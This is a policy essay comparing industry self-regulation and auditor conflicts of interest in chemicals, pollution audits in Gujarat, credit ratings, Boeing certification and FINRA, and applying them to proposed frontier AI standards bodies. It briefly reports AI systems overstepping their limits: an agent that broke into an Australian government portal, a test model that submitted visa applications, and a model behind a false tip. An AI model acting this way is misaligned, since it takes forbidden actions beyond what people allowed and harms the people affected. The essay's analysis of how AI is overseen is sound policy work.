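King and Lenox tested whether Responsible Care members cut pollution faster than other companies, using federal records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. Responsible Care grew from 130 of these firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996. Its members were mostly large, so they owned about a third of the facilities.

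A simple total in pounds would have been misleading, since some chemicals are far more dangerous than others. King and Lenox therefore calculated each facility's emissions as

E = Σ w × e,

where e is the number of pounds of a chemical that the facility released and w is the weight for its toxicity. They based w on the amount that triggers emergency action if a company spills it. That amount is one pound for a highly toxic chemical such as arsenic and 5,000 pounds for a mild one such as isopropyl alcohol. A pound of arsenic therefore counted 5,000 times as much.

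They then compared each facility's score with the expected score for a facility of the same size, in the same branch of the industry and the same year. A facility that emitted more than expected counted as relatively dirty, even if its total was small. They averaged the results across each company's facilities, giving larger facilities more weight.

Companies that polluted heavily for their sector were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. Members also improved more slowly than non-members, relative to similar companies. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant. But this check relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

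The study is stronger evidence that the programme didn't help than that it did harm. Toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half across the whole industry. After 1990 members kept improving at about their old pace, while non-members began to improve faster. The statistical models explained only a small part of the year-to-year changes, and the study did not cover accidents or worker safety, where members might have done better.

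King and Lenox suggested that membership could act as a "smoke screen". A dirty company could join, point to the programme when critics complained, and make little effort to improve. Cleaner members would have trouble proving they were different. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) also discussed free riding, in which a company shares the industry's better reputation without paying for the improvements.

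The association later made the programme stricter. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the trade press, Basta called the programme's mandatory compliance and auditing "remarkable". In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cited a federal report that credited the research with a direct role in improving the programme.

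Outside checks make it harder for a member to do nothing, but they are not evidence that emissions then fell faster. An auditor who certifies a management system confirms that a company has procedures and follows them, so a company can pass and still pollute more than its competitors.

### Does frontier AI resemble nuclear power or chemicals?

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws eight lessons for AI from aviation and nuclear power. It argues that voluntary initiatives can serve an important function, and makes five recommendations for industry consortia and two for national regulators. But it describes consortia as key to better safety in both industries. Successes alone cannot show which features matter, because a failed programme may have had the same ones. Comparing these cases with Responsible Care helps to identify the differences.

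| | INPO | CAST | Responsible Care, 1990–1996 | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do others pay for one company's accident? | Yes, by law and through public opinion | Partly, if passengers lose confidence | Partly, through reputation | Partly, through new laws |
| Can outsiders see failures? | Major accidents | Crashes | Reported emissions, with effort | Often only if the company discloses them |
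| Is there an agreed measure? | Several, including emergency shutdowns | Fatal accidents | Companies set their own targets | No |
| Who belongs? | All 22 licence holders | Nearly the whole industry | 130 to 160 of about 1,500 firms | Six firms in the Frontier Model Forum |
| What public power stands behind it? | The NRC can close a plant | The FAA can ground an airline | No regulator enforced the codes | It varies by country |

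AI developers have some reason to worry about each other's mistakes. After an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal, Australia announced obligations for frontier companies in general. But no law makes Anthropic pay for damage that an OpenAI model causes, and customers who lose trust in one developer can switch to another. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews proposals to use nuclear liability law as a precedent for AI. Making the operator liable and requiring it to carry insurance would give each developer a reason to be careful. To give developers a reason to inspect their rivals, the law would also have to make them share the largest losses, as American reactor owners do.

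The damage from a misaligned model is also easier to overlook than a plane crash, as the false tip in Philadelphia showed. Even when a failure is public, companies may disagree on how serious it was. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about airworthiness standards, and that AI capabilities change quickly. CAST could rank its projects because everyone accepted the list of past crashes. To use the same method, AI developers would first have to agree on whether Kestrel's logging fault belonged on their own list of failures.

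The best reason for optimism is that there are few leading developers, so their chief executives could meet in one room, as the nuclear utilities' do. But nuclear operators can't easily avoid INPO, because each needs a licence and insurance, and a company can release an open-weight model without either. Even INPO has had little contact with some of the companies designing new reactors, especially very small ones, Place told the American Nuclear Society in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). AI developers also compete much harder than the early nuclear utilities did, so a lesson about safety may also be a trade secret.

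Like INPO, the Frontier Model Forum has a confidential channel for warnings, but it does not inspect its members' laboratories or grade what it finds. Members could add inspections and grades without a new law. They would then have an AI version of INPO, but without a regulator like the NRC to back it.

That difference could decide whether such a body works. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", such as a regulator, independent certifiers or the press. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a US commission considered an INPO-style body for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said the body would be in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

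American developers do face the threat of government intervention, since the government has reportedly stopped some releases, but they can hardly build a common standard around criteria it has not specified. A nuclear utility knows which NRC rules it has to meet before INPO asks it to do better, but AI developers in the United States do not yet have such a legal minimum.

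## What happens when the inspected party chooses or pays the inspector?

A legal minimum for AI would still need inspectors to check that developers meet it. Governments often leave such checks to private firms, which the inspected company usually chooses and pays. This creates a conflict of interest, but its harm is hard to measure because companies with lenient inspectors may differ from the rest in other ways. Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat solved this problem by changing the arrangement for a randomly chosen half of a group of factories.

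### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants hired and paid their own auditors. The regulator certified auditors and could strike off any who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, but hardly anyone checked the audits. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably inventing readings.

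The researchers worked with the regulator on an experiment covering 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. The usual system stayed in place for 240 plants. For the other 233, four things changed:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
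4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end, the colleges also took repeat readings at a sample of plants under the usual system. Auditors had reported airborne particles above the legal limit at 7% of these plants, but the colleges found 59% above it. Auditors had put 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. Inventing a reading just under the limit was probably safe, since it kept the plant out of trouble.

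Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the usual system falsely showed that a plant complied. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

Plants in the new system also polluted less than the others. About six months after the last audits, their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network the four economists belong to, puts the reduction at 28%.

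Nearly all of this reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator was much harsher on extreme violations, so the dirtiest plants had the most to fear from honest audits. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases when a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70% when emissions were more than ten times the limit.

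The experiment shows that the package worked as a whole, but not how much assignment, central payment, repeat readings and accuracy pay each contributed, because the treated plants got them together. Some separate evidence supports accuracy pay. Reported pollution at the treated plants had been falling during the first year and jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that auditors became more honest. But accuracy pay began at all these plants at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump.

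Duflo and colleagues argued that each part of the reform depended on the others. If a central pool paid the auditors but plants could still choose them, plants would look for lenient ones. If auditors earned more but nobody repeated their readings, they could keep the extra money and go on inventing numbers. In terms of Laffont and Tirole's condition, the repeat readings and bonuses made honesty worth more to an auditor. The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits. But they measured only two years, and the colleges might eventually have begun colluding with auditors too.

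### Gujarat after the experiment

In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors statewide. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the plant nor an official can, and the plant pays a fixed price. According to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, the new guidelines also required checks on auditors' accuracy.

India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), later examined 26 of the scheme's reports from 2017 to 2019. According to CAG's *Other important issues* (2022), only six calculated the plant's total air emissions, and five of those totals were wrong. The regulator had not asked auditors for the missing figures. Some readings did not match the regulator's own inspections, and the public could not see any of the reports. The regulator was also short of staff because the state government had abolished 223 of its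 728 posts in 2018. Meanwhile, the number of permits the regulator had issued more than tripled between 2008 and 2020.

CAG's findings are evidence that a government can fix auditors' incentives and then fail to use what the auditors submit. CAG did not test whether auditors were lying, so the findings don't suggest that random assignment had stopped working.

### How banks shopped for credit ratings

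A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. Rating agencies at first sold these opinions to investors by subscription. In 1970 they switched to the issuer-pays model, in which the party selling a bond chooses and pays the agency that rates it, as the US Senate's investigations subcommittee recounts in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011).

In the years before 2008, banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities and wanted the top rating, triple-A, for as much of each bundle as possible. The law required many pension funds, insurers and banks to hold highly rated assets, so a lower rating meant fewer buyers. A bank could show a planned deal to several rating agencies, find out roughly what rating each would give, and hire the most generous.

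Shopping for ratings inflates them even if every analyst is honest. Suppose three agencies estimate that a triple-A security needs a cushion against losses of 20%, 25% and 30%, respectively. The bank hires the agency that requires 20%, and investors never learn that the other two would have demanded more. Those two agencies also learn that they lost the business because they were too strict.

The banks then collected the lower-rated slices that were hard to sell and repackaged them as new securities called collateralised debt obligations. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, set up by Congress, found that about 80% of these securities received triple-A ratings, although they consisted mostly of lower-rated slices.

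Starting in July 2007, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two largest rating agencies, downgraded first hundreds and then thousands of mortgage securities. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were eventually downgraded. The Senate subcommittee blamed the agencies more than most did, concluding that the mass downgrades, perhaps more than any other single event, were "the immediate trigger for the financial crisis" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2011).

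It is less clear how much of this was due to who paid. The agencies could have been wrong without being biased, because their models underestimated how many borrowers could default at once. The agencies were also overwhelmed. HousingWire reported that examiners from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that none of the three main agencies had specific, comprehensive written procedures for rating these securities. Moody's wrote in a 2007 filing, later quoted by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, that it lacked the first-hand knowledge to verify what issuers told it. An agency working for investors might have made many of the same mistakes.

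Two comparisons cited by Duflo and colleagues suggest that money also affected ratings. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that within one agency, the team monitoring existing ratings judged these securities more accurately than the team handling new business. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Neither study was an experiment, but honest mistakes alone would not easily explain either pattern.

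Having issuers pay for ratings is defensible. Investors can easily share ratings with people who haven't paid, so agencies struggle to survive on subscriptions, whereas issuer-paid ratings are free for everyone to see. Agencies also have reputations to protect, but a mortgage security may fail years after the agency has collected its fee. According to HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis*, the Senate subcommittee also objected to the agencies' dependence on Wall Street firms for new business.

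The reforms mostly left this dependence in place. In 2008 the rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge for their work upfront, so losing a deal cost them less. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave the SEC more power to inspect and punish the agencies and required federal regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules. It kept an earlier ban on the SEC regulating the substance of ratings.

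The US Senate had voted for something close to the first part of the Gujarat experiment, an amendment by Senator Al Franken under which a board would have assigned a rating agency to each new security of this type. The final law replaced the amendment with a study, and the SEC never created the board. Issuers still choose and pay the agencies that rate their securities.

### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

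In American aviation, the inspector may work for the company being inspected. The regulator, the FAA, authorises some of Boeing's engineers to check on its behalf that designs meet federal rules. Boeing pays and manages these engineers.

When Boeing fitted larger engines to its 737 to make the 737 MAX, the aircraft handled differently in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor at a time and could push the nose down without any command from the pilots. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings set off the software repeatedly on two new aircraft, in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Both crashed, killing 346 people.

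*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month inquiry, identifies four matters on which the FAA's representatives at Boeing failed to act on its behalf. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Four representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

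In 2013, Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". A representative agreed, again apparently without telling the FAA. In 2016, a representative asked inside Boeing whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly, and how faulty sensor data would affect it. Boeing did not properly address these concerns, and the FAA never heard about them. Another representative knew that Boeing was delivering aircraft whose warning about disagreeing sensors did not work, but did not tell the FAA.

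Boeing's managers also withheld information from the regulator. In March 2016 they approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.

Some of this was legal. Boeing had no duty to share the simulator result, for example, and Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had followed the rules. The committee took that as proof that the rules were inadequate. Its best evidence of a wider problem is Boeing's own 2016 survey, in which 39% of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

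The committee called the FAA's failure "regulatory capture". By Carpenter and Moss's test, it has a stronger case than most who use the term, because it documented decisions in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. One of these decisions concerned lightning protection on a different aircraft, the 787. But much of what went wrong with MCAS has a simpler explanation than capture, which is that the FAA's staff did not know about risks they might otherwise have objected to.

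### What the FAA's defence does and does not justify

The main argument for delegation is that the FAA could not do the work alone. In March 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told a Senate hearing that doing so would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Company engineers also know a new aircraft better than a visiting official could.

The history of MCAS partly supports him. A Boeing representative had asked in 2015 whether the software was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and the concerns about repeated activation followed in 2016. So the people with delegated authority had noticed the main dangers more than two years before the first crash, and more inspectors at the FAA might not have spotted them sooner. But the warnings stayed inside Boeing, which had a schedule to keep and controlled the careers of the people who gave them. The FAA's shortage of experts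 is a good reason to use Boeing's engineers, but not a reason to let Boeing decide what they tell the FAA.

Congress kept delegation but tried to fix the reporting. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each new representative and may fine a company that interferes with one. The FAA must also check the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on critical systems.

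Pressure on representatives continued after the new law. In 2024 an expert panel required by the Act reported that Boeing had reorganised the system and made retaliation harder, but that managers could still retaliate, for example through pay. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, alleging among other things that an employee had pressed a representative to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on time, even though the representative had judged that it did not meet the standards.

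Later that month, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors issuing them in the others. It had stopped Boeing from doing so for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. The FAA said the change would free its inspectors to watch the production line. The arrangement also lets the FAA compare Boeing's decisions with its own, a little like the repeat readings in Gujarat.

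### Does the same defence work for frontier models?

The case that governments lack experts is even stronger for AI than for aviation. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), by two former government AI officials and a colleague, notes that the people able to test frontier models well have increasingly moved to the private sector. A public overseer will probably have to rely on private testers for years, and sometimes on the developers' own engineers.

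An oversight body that is short of capacity can rely on private auditors without letting developers choose or pay them. Gujarat's regulator was also short of capacity, and private auditors did the routine work under both the old system and the reformed one. The reform changed who selected the auditors, who paid them and who checked their readings.

The Council on Foreign Relations article compares company-funded AI evaluators with issuer-paid rating agencies. The comparison only partly fits METR, which took no fee from Anthropic for its November assessment, but Anthropic still decided whether to give METR access. Companies generally grant access to frontier models at their own discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement.

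Some AI companies therefore choose their evaluators but do not pay them. The Gujarat experiment did not test this combination, though Duflo and colleagues expected central payment without random assignment to fail because plants would still shop for lenient auditors. METR's critical reviews are evidence against that prediction, but they come from a single evaluator, and the company involved has so far tolerated criticism.

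Random assignment would be harder in AI than in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year. Few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and each needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggested assignments longer than a year for inspectors who have to learn a client's business. That could work for AI, but it would give testers and developers more time to become friends.

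Repeat readings would also cost more, because the faults that matter may be rare. The hypothetical Kestrel's logging fails in 3 of every 1,000 runs. If a second tester repeats 200 runs, the chance of seeing no failure is 0.997²⁰⁰, or about 55%. The repeat runs would therefore usually fail to expose a first tester who dishonestly reported a clean result, and an honest tester who reported the fault could look inaccurate and lose a bonus. With 1,000 repeat runs, the chance of missing the fault falls to about 5%, but the runs must be long and realistic enough for the fault to appear, and the second tester needs the same access as the first.

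## How did a plan for a supervised US regulator become a plan for a company-run authority?

In July 2026 the head of Google DeepMind proposed an American standards body to test frontier models. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices US stockbrokers under a public supervisor. By late September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a body that was also based on FINRA but had no public supervisor.

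### A private regulator with a public supervisor

FINRA writes rules for more than 3,000 brokerage firms, examines the firms and punishes those that break the rules. It spends more than $1 billion a year, about a hundred times the budget of the American AI testing centre, and most of the money comes from the firms' fees. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, supervises FINRA.

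Congress authorised this arrangement in 1938, when the SEC was too small to watch thousands of scattered dealers. The law let dealers form an association, register it with the SEC and discipline one another. William O. Douglas, then the SEC's chairman, compared the government's role to keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), registered in 1939.

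Joining the NASD was voluntary at first. But the law let members deny outsiders the discounts that dealers gave each other, so staying out was expensive. In 1983 Congress made membership compulsory for nearly every firm that trades with the public. The NASD became FINRA in 2007, when it took over the New York Stock Exchange's oversight of brokerage firms.

FINRA's penalties have force because membership is compulsory. In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $13 million. A federal appeals court had ruled in 2011 that FINRA cannot sue a firm to collect a fine. Firms pay anyway, because FINRA can suspend or expel them, and an expelled firm can no longer legally do most of its business.

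The SEC approves most of FINRA's rules and can inspect its work. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. In 2024 another appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC could review the decision, because a private body probably cannot hold that power alone under the US Constitution.

### The missing odd eighths

Dealers influenced the NASD despite SEC supervision, even though the NASD both regulated them and owned the Nasdaq stock market where they traded. A Nasdaq dealer quoted a price to buy a share and a higher price to sell it, and earned the difference, called the spread. Prices moved in eighths of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. With many dealers competing for the same orders, spreads of one eighth should have been common.

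In 1994 *Why do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, by the finance professors William Christie and Paul Schultz, examined 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares. For 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted a price ending in one, three, five or seven eighths. That left only quarters, so the spread could not fall below 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose at least $250 to the spread, compared with a minimum of $125 if dealers had used every eighth.

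Christie and Schultz tested innocent explanations, such as differences in trading activity, but none explained the pattern. Prices alone could not prove that the dealers had an understanding. But when newspapers reported the findings in late May 1994, dealers in Intel, Microsoft, Cisco and Amgen suddenly began using odd eighths, and spreads in those shares fell by nearly half.

The SEC investigated, using recordings of traders' phone calls, and published its report in August 1996. Dealers had followed a pricing convention and put pressure on those who broke it. The NASD had known of evidence for this since about 1990 but had not acted on it properly. Meanwhile, it had energetically pursued small firms whose quick electronic trades were costing the big dealers money. The SEC judged that dealers had too much influence over the NASD's rules and discipline.

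This case comes closer than most to Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. The public interest in competitive prices was clear, the NASD repeatedly favoured dealers over it, and the SEC documented how the dealers applied pressure.

The NASD gave people from outside the industry a majority on its board and agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better surveillance and enforcement. It also moved regulation into a subsidiary separate from its stock market, and later sold the stock market. Even after these reforms, FINRA and the SEC both missed the fraud of Bernard Madoff, whose brokerage they had examined.

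Christie and Schultz could find the pattern because researchers had access to the quotes. An AI body that published every model's test scores would let outsiders look for similar patterns. If the body allowed one logging failure in 1,000 runs and a suspicious number of models scored just inside that limit, a statistician might notice, as the researchers in Gujarat noticed factory readings bunched just below the legal maximum. Outsiders couldn't see such a pattern if the body published only certificates.

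### Hassabis and the Treasury

Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, published his plan in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July. He wrote that artificial general intelligence was "probably only a few short years away" and proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body led by the United States. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and deception. Submission would be voluntary at first and become a condition of deployment in the United States once the process had proved effective.

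The NASD also went from voluntary to compulsory, but the change took 44 years. Hassabis presumably has a much shorter period in mind. Until testing became compulsory, a developer that expected a bad result could decline the test.

Thirty days may also be too short to test for a rare fault, repair it and test again. Suppose the rules allow one logging failure in 1,000 runs, and the hypothetical Kestrel fails three times in 1,000. In 5,000 runs, a model exactly at the limit would fail about 5 times and Kestrel about 15 times. If the body rejected any model with 10 or more failures, it would wrongly reject the model at the limit about 3% of the time and wrongly pass Kestrel about 7% of the time. If each realistic run lasts eight hours and the testers can do 100 at once, 5,000 runs take almost 17 days. The company would then have 13 days to repair the fault, and a full second test would miss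 the deadline.

According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), the body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. That would be a much larger power than FINRA has, and it would need firm legal backing because competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Unlike FINRA, which answers to a commission with several members, the Treasury's version would have reported to a single Treasury official, according to Gadinis (2026) in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. One official can decide faster than a commission but is also easier for a company or a president to pressure.

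### The order that stalled

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had begun discussing a safety standards body among themselves before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called in September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* attributed this timing to people familiar with the talks.

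On 14 September President Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The next day, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies now planned to proceed without government oversight. They had first wanted a federally supervised body, but a draft executive order did not get enough support within the administration. They hoped to launch their own body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and had considered several well-known people for chief executive.

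Later reports, which Stan summarised, said the authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. None of the reports explained what would happen to a company that ignored the authority.

Hassabis's plan is public, and OpenAI has confirmed the cooperation. But much of this account comes from anonymous sources, including the authority's name, its timetable, the reason the executive order stalled and the decision to do without the government. Some of these sources may want the companies to look like reluctant self-regulators. By early December, no launch, chief executive or list of further members had become public.

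The reported sequence of events affects whether this plan counts as replacing a public body. If the sources are right, the companies asked for a supervisor and the administration did not provide one, so they would be filling a gap they had not wanted. The plan would look different if one of them had privately lobbied against the order while publicly supporting supervision, but there is no public evidence of that.

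### An accord and a task force

The White House soon produced a looser arrangement of its own. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said it had "a tremendous self-policing aspect". Its four parts focus on internal controls and independent audits. Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would keep to self-regulation.

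Connor Martin points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the pact's signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls. The word "will" appears once, in a promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. When he worked at the US Treasury, Martin negotiated binding security agreements with companies under a law that required each agreement to be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce.

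Martin also doubts that the accord changes what companies gain from racing ahead. A business will move money from new capabilities to safety only if the next dollar spent on safety earns as much, and Anthropic lost $8 billion on its operations in 2025. He may underrate the commercial value of safety, since banks and hospitals have reason to avoid unreliable models. But a pledge without penalties gives a company that sees no such value little reason to spend more on safety.

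Londono (2026) was more favorable in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute. He called the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, though it left other questions open.

On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to work out what the federal government should be responsible for. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. He chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, so he has supervised FINRA and knows the model better than most officials. The members include the vice president and Bessent, according to Semafor's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026).

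The task force adopted its charter on 15 October. It had 120 days from then to do its work, so its deadline is around 12 February 2027. Semafor's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026) reported that the task force asked the president's science advisers to assess AI risk in three areas, one of which is "model control and accountability". According to the White House, the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

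Emil Michael, one of the vice chairs, is to build a system for developers to warn the government about breaches, jailbreaks and similar problems. The leaders have already told companies they will not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", according to The Next Web's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

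In early December the six companies agreed on dates for carrying out the accord (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. These commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

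The auditors will therefore arrive up to a month before the standards they are supposed to check, and each company will write its own standards. If Kestrel's developer decided that three logging failures in 1,000 runs were acceptable, an honest auditor could confirm that the company had met its own standard. Each company also hires its own auditor, an arrangement that worked badly for factories in Gujarat and for credit ratings. A common standard from the planned authority would fix the first problem, and assigning auditors at random would help with the second.

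### The authority beside FINRA

| Feature | FINRA | Standards Authority, as reported by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | Federal securities law | None |
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers who deal with the public | Voluntary; three founders |
| Supervisor | The SEC | None |
| Approval of rules | The SEC approves most of them | By the authority itself, presumably |
| Board | Public members outnumber industry members | Not announced |
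| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Not announced |
| Appeal | Within FINRA, then the SEC, then a federal court | Not announced |

The authority could probably copy some of these features without a new law. Its founders could give outsiders most of the board seats, write a scale of fines into the membership contract and appoint retired judges to hear appeals. FINRA's protections for the public came partly from such choices, made after the odd-eighths scandal.

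A contract cannot make anyone join or stay, however. Let V be what membership is worth to a company, and C the cost of obeying an order from the authority. The company has a financial reason to obey only if

C ≤ V.

If C is larger, the company does better by leaving. Suppose the authority tells Kestrel's developer to delay the release, which would cost the company $200 million. Membership is worth $50 million to the company because it reassures some customers and lowers insurance premiums. The company would be $150 million better off if it resigned.

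For a broker, V is close to the value of its whole American business, because leaving FINRA means closing most of it. FINRA can therefore collect fines even though it can't sue for them. Even without a law, V could rise for members of an AI authority if governments bought only certified models, insurers refused to cover uncertified ones, or cloud companies refused to host them. A refusal to host would be unusually strong because Google, a founder, is also one of the largest cloud companies. But rivals would have good reason to complain if Google shut them out for failing a standard it had helped to write.

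The founders may also need protection from competition law before they can enforce anything serious. Amodei asked the government to waive antitrust restrictions so that developers could work together on safety. Martin thinks Trump's signature on the accord could plausibly signal that enforcers would choose not to act. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, helps lead the task force. But such a signal would not legally exempt the founders, and a later administration could take a different view.

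### Why would companies want this, and why would Meta not?

The companies have a reasonable case. They have most of the people who can test frontier models, they could start within months, and according to the anonymous accounts they asked for public supervision first. One shared standard would also be better than six private ones. A company considering a costly delay would know that its main competitors had accepted the same test.

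They may also have a less public-spirited reason. Peltzman's model suggests that politicians respond to pressure from voters as well as from industry, and public alarm about AI was growing in September. Setting up a moderate body early could persuade Congress not to create a strict one. They could also be sincerely concerned about safety, and outsiders would have trouble telling the two motives apart.

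Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised Trump against the standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Meta had reason to be wary, since three competitors would write standards it might have to meet. Stigler would have expected leading firms to use such rules against other firms. If the standards required a very large safety department, for example, the founding companies could afford one more easily than a small developer could.

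But Meta is not a small developer, and it may have wanted less oversight of any kind. Two weeks later it signed the accord, which committed it to less. If its reported objection was really to a club of three rivals, a body with open membership and a public majority on its board would partly address it.

Other critics think companies should not oversee themselves at all. In September Bill Gates said self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised the idea. Their objection applies more to the planned authority than to FINRA, which a public supervisor can overrule.

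### Five unresolved questions

In July, when the plan still included a supervisor, the Council on Foreign Relations article on designing an AI regulator identified five unresolved questions, though it accepted that a body modelled on FINRA could be a reasonable answer. Most of those questions are harder to resolve without a supervisor.

The first was independence. FINRA requires public members to outnumber industry members on its board, but the article describes a worry about "composition drift", in which the public members' interests gradually change. A retired professor with no ties to the industry might join the board, then start advising a fund that owns AI shares, and still count as a public member. The SEC can at least question FINRA about such cases. In the planned authority, that job would fall to the board itself or to journalists.

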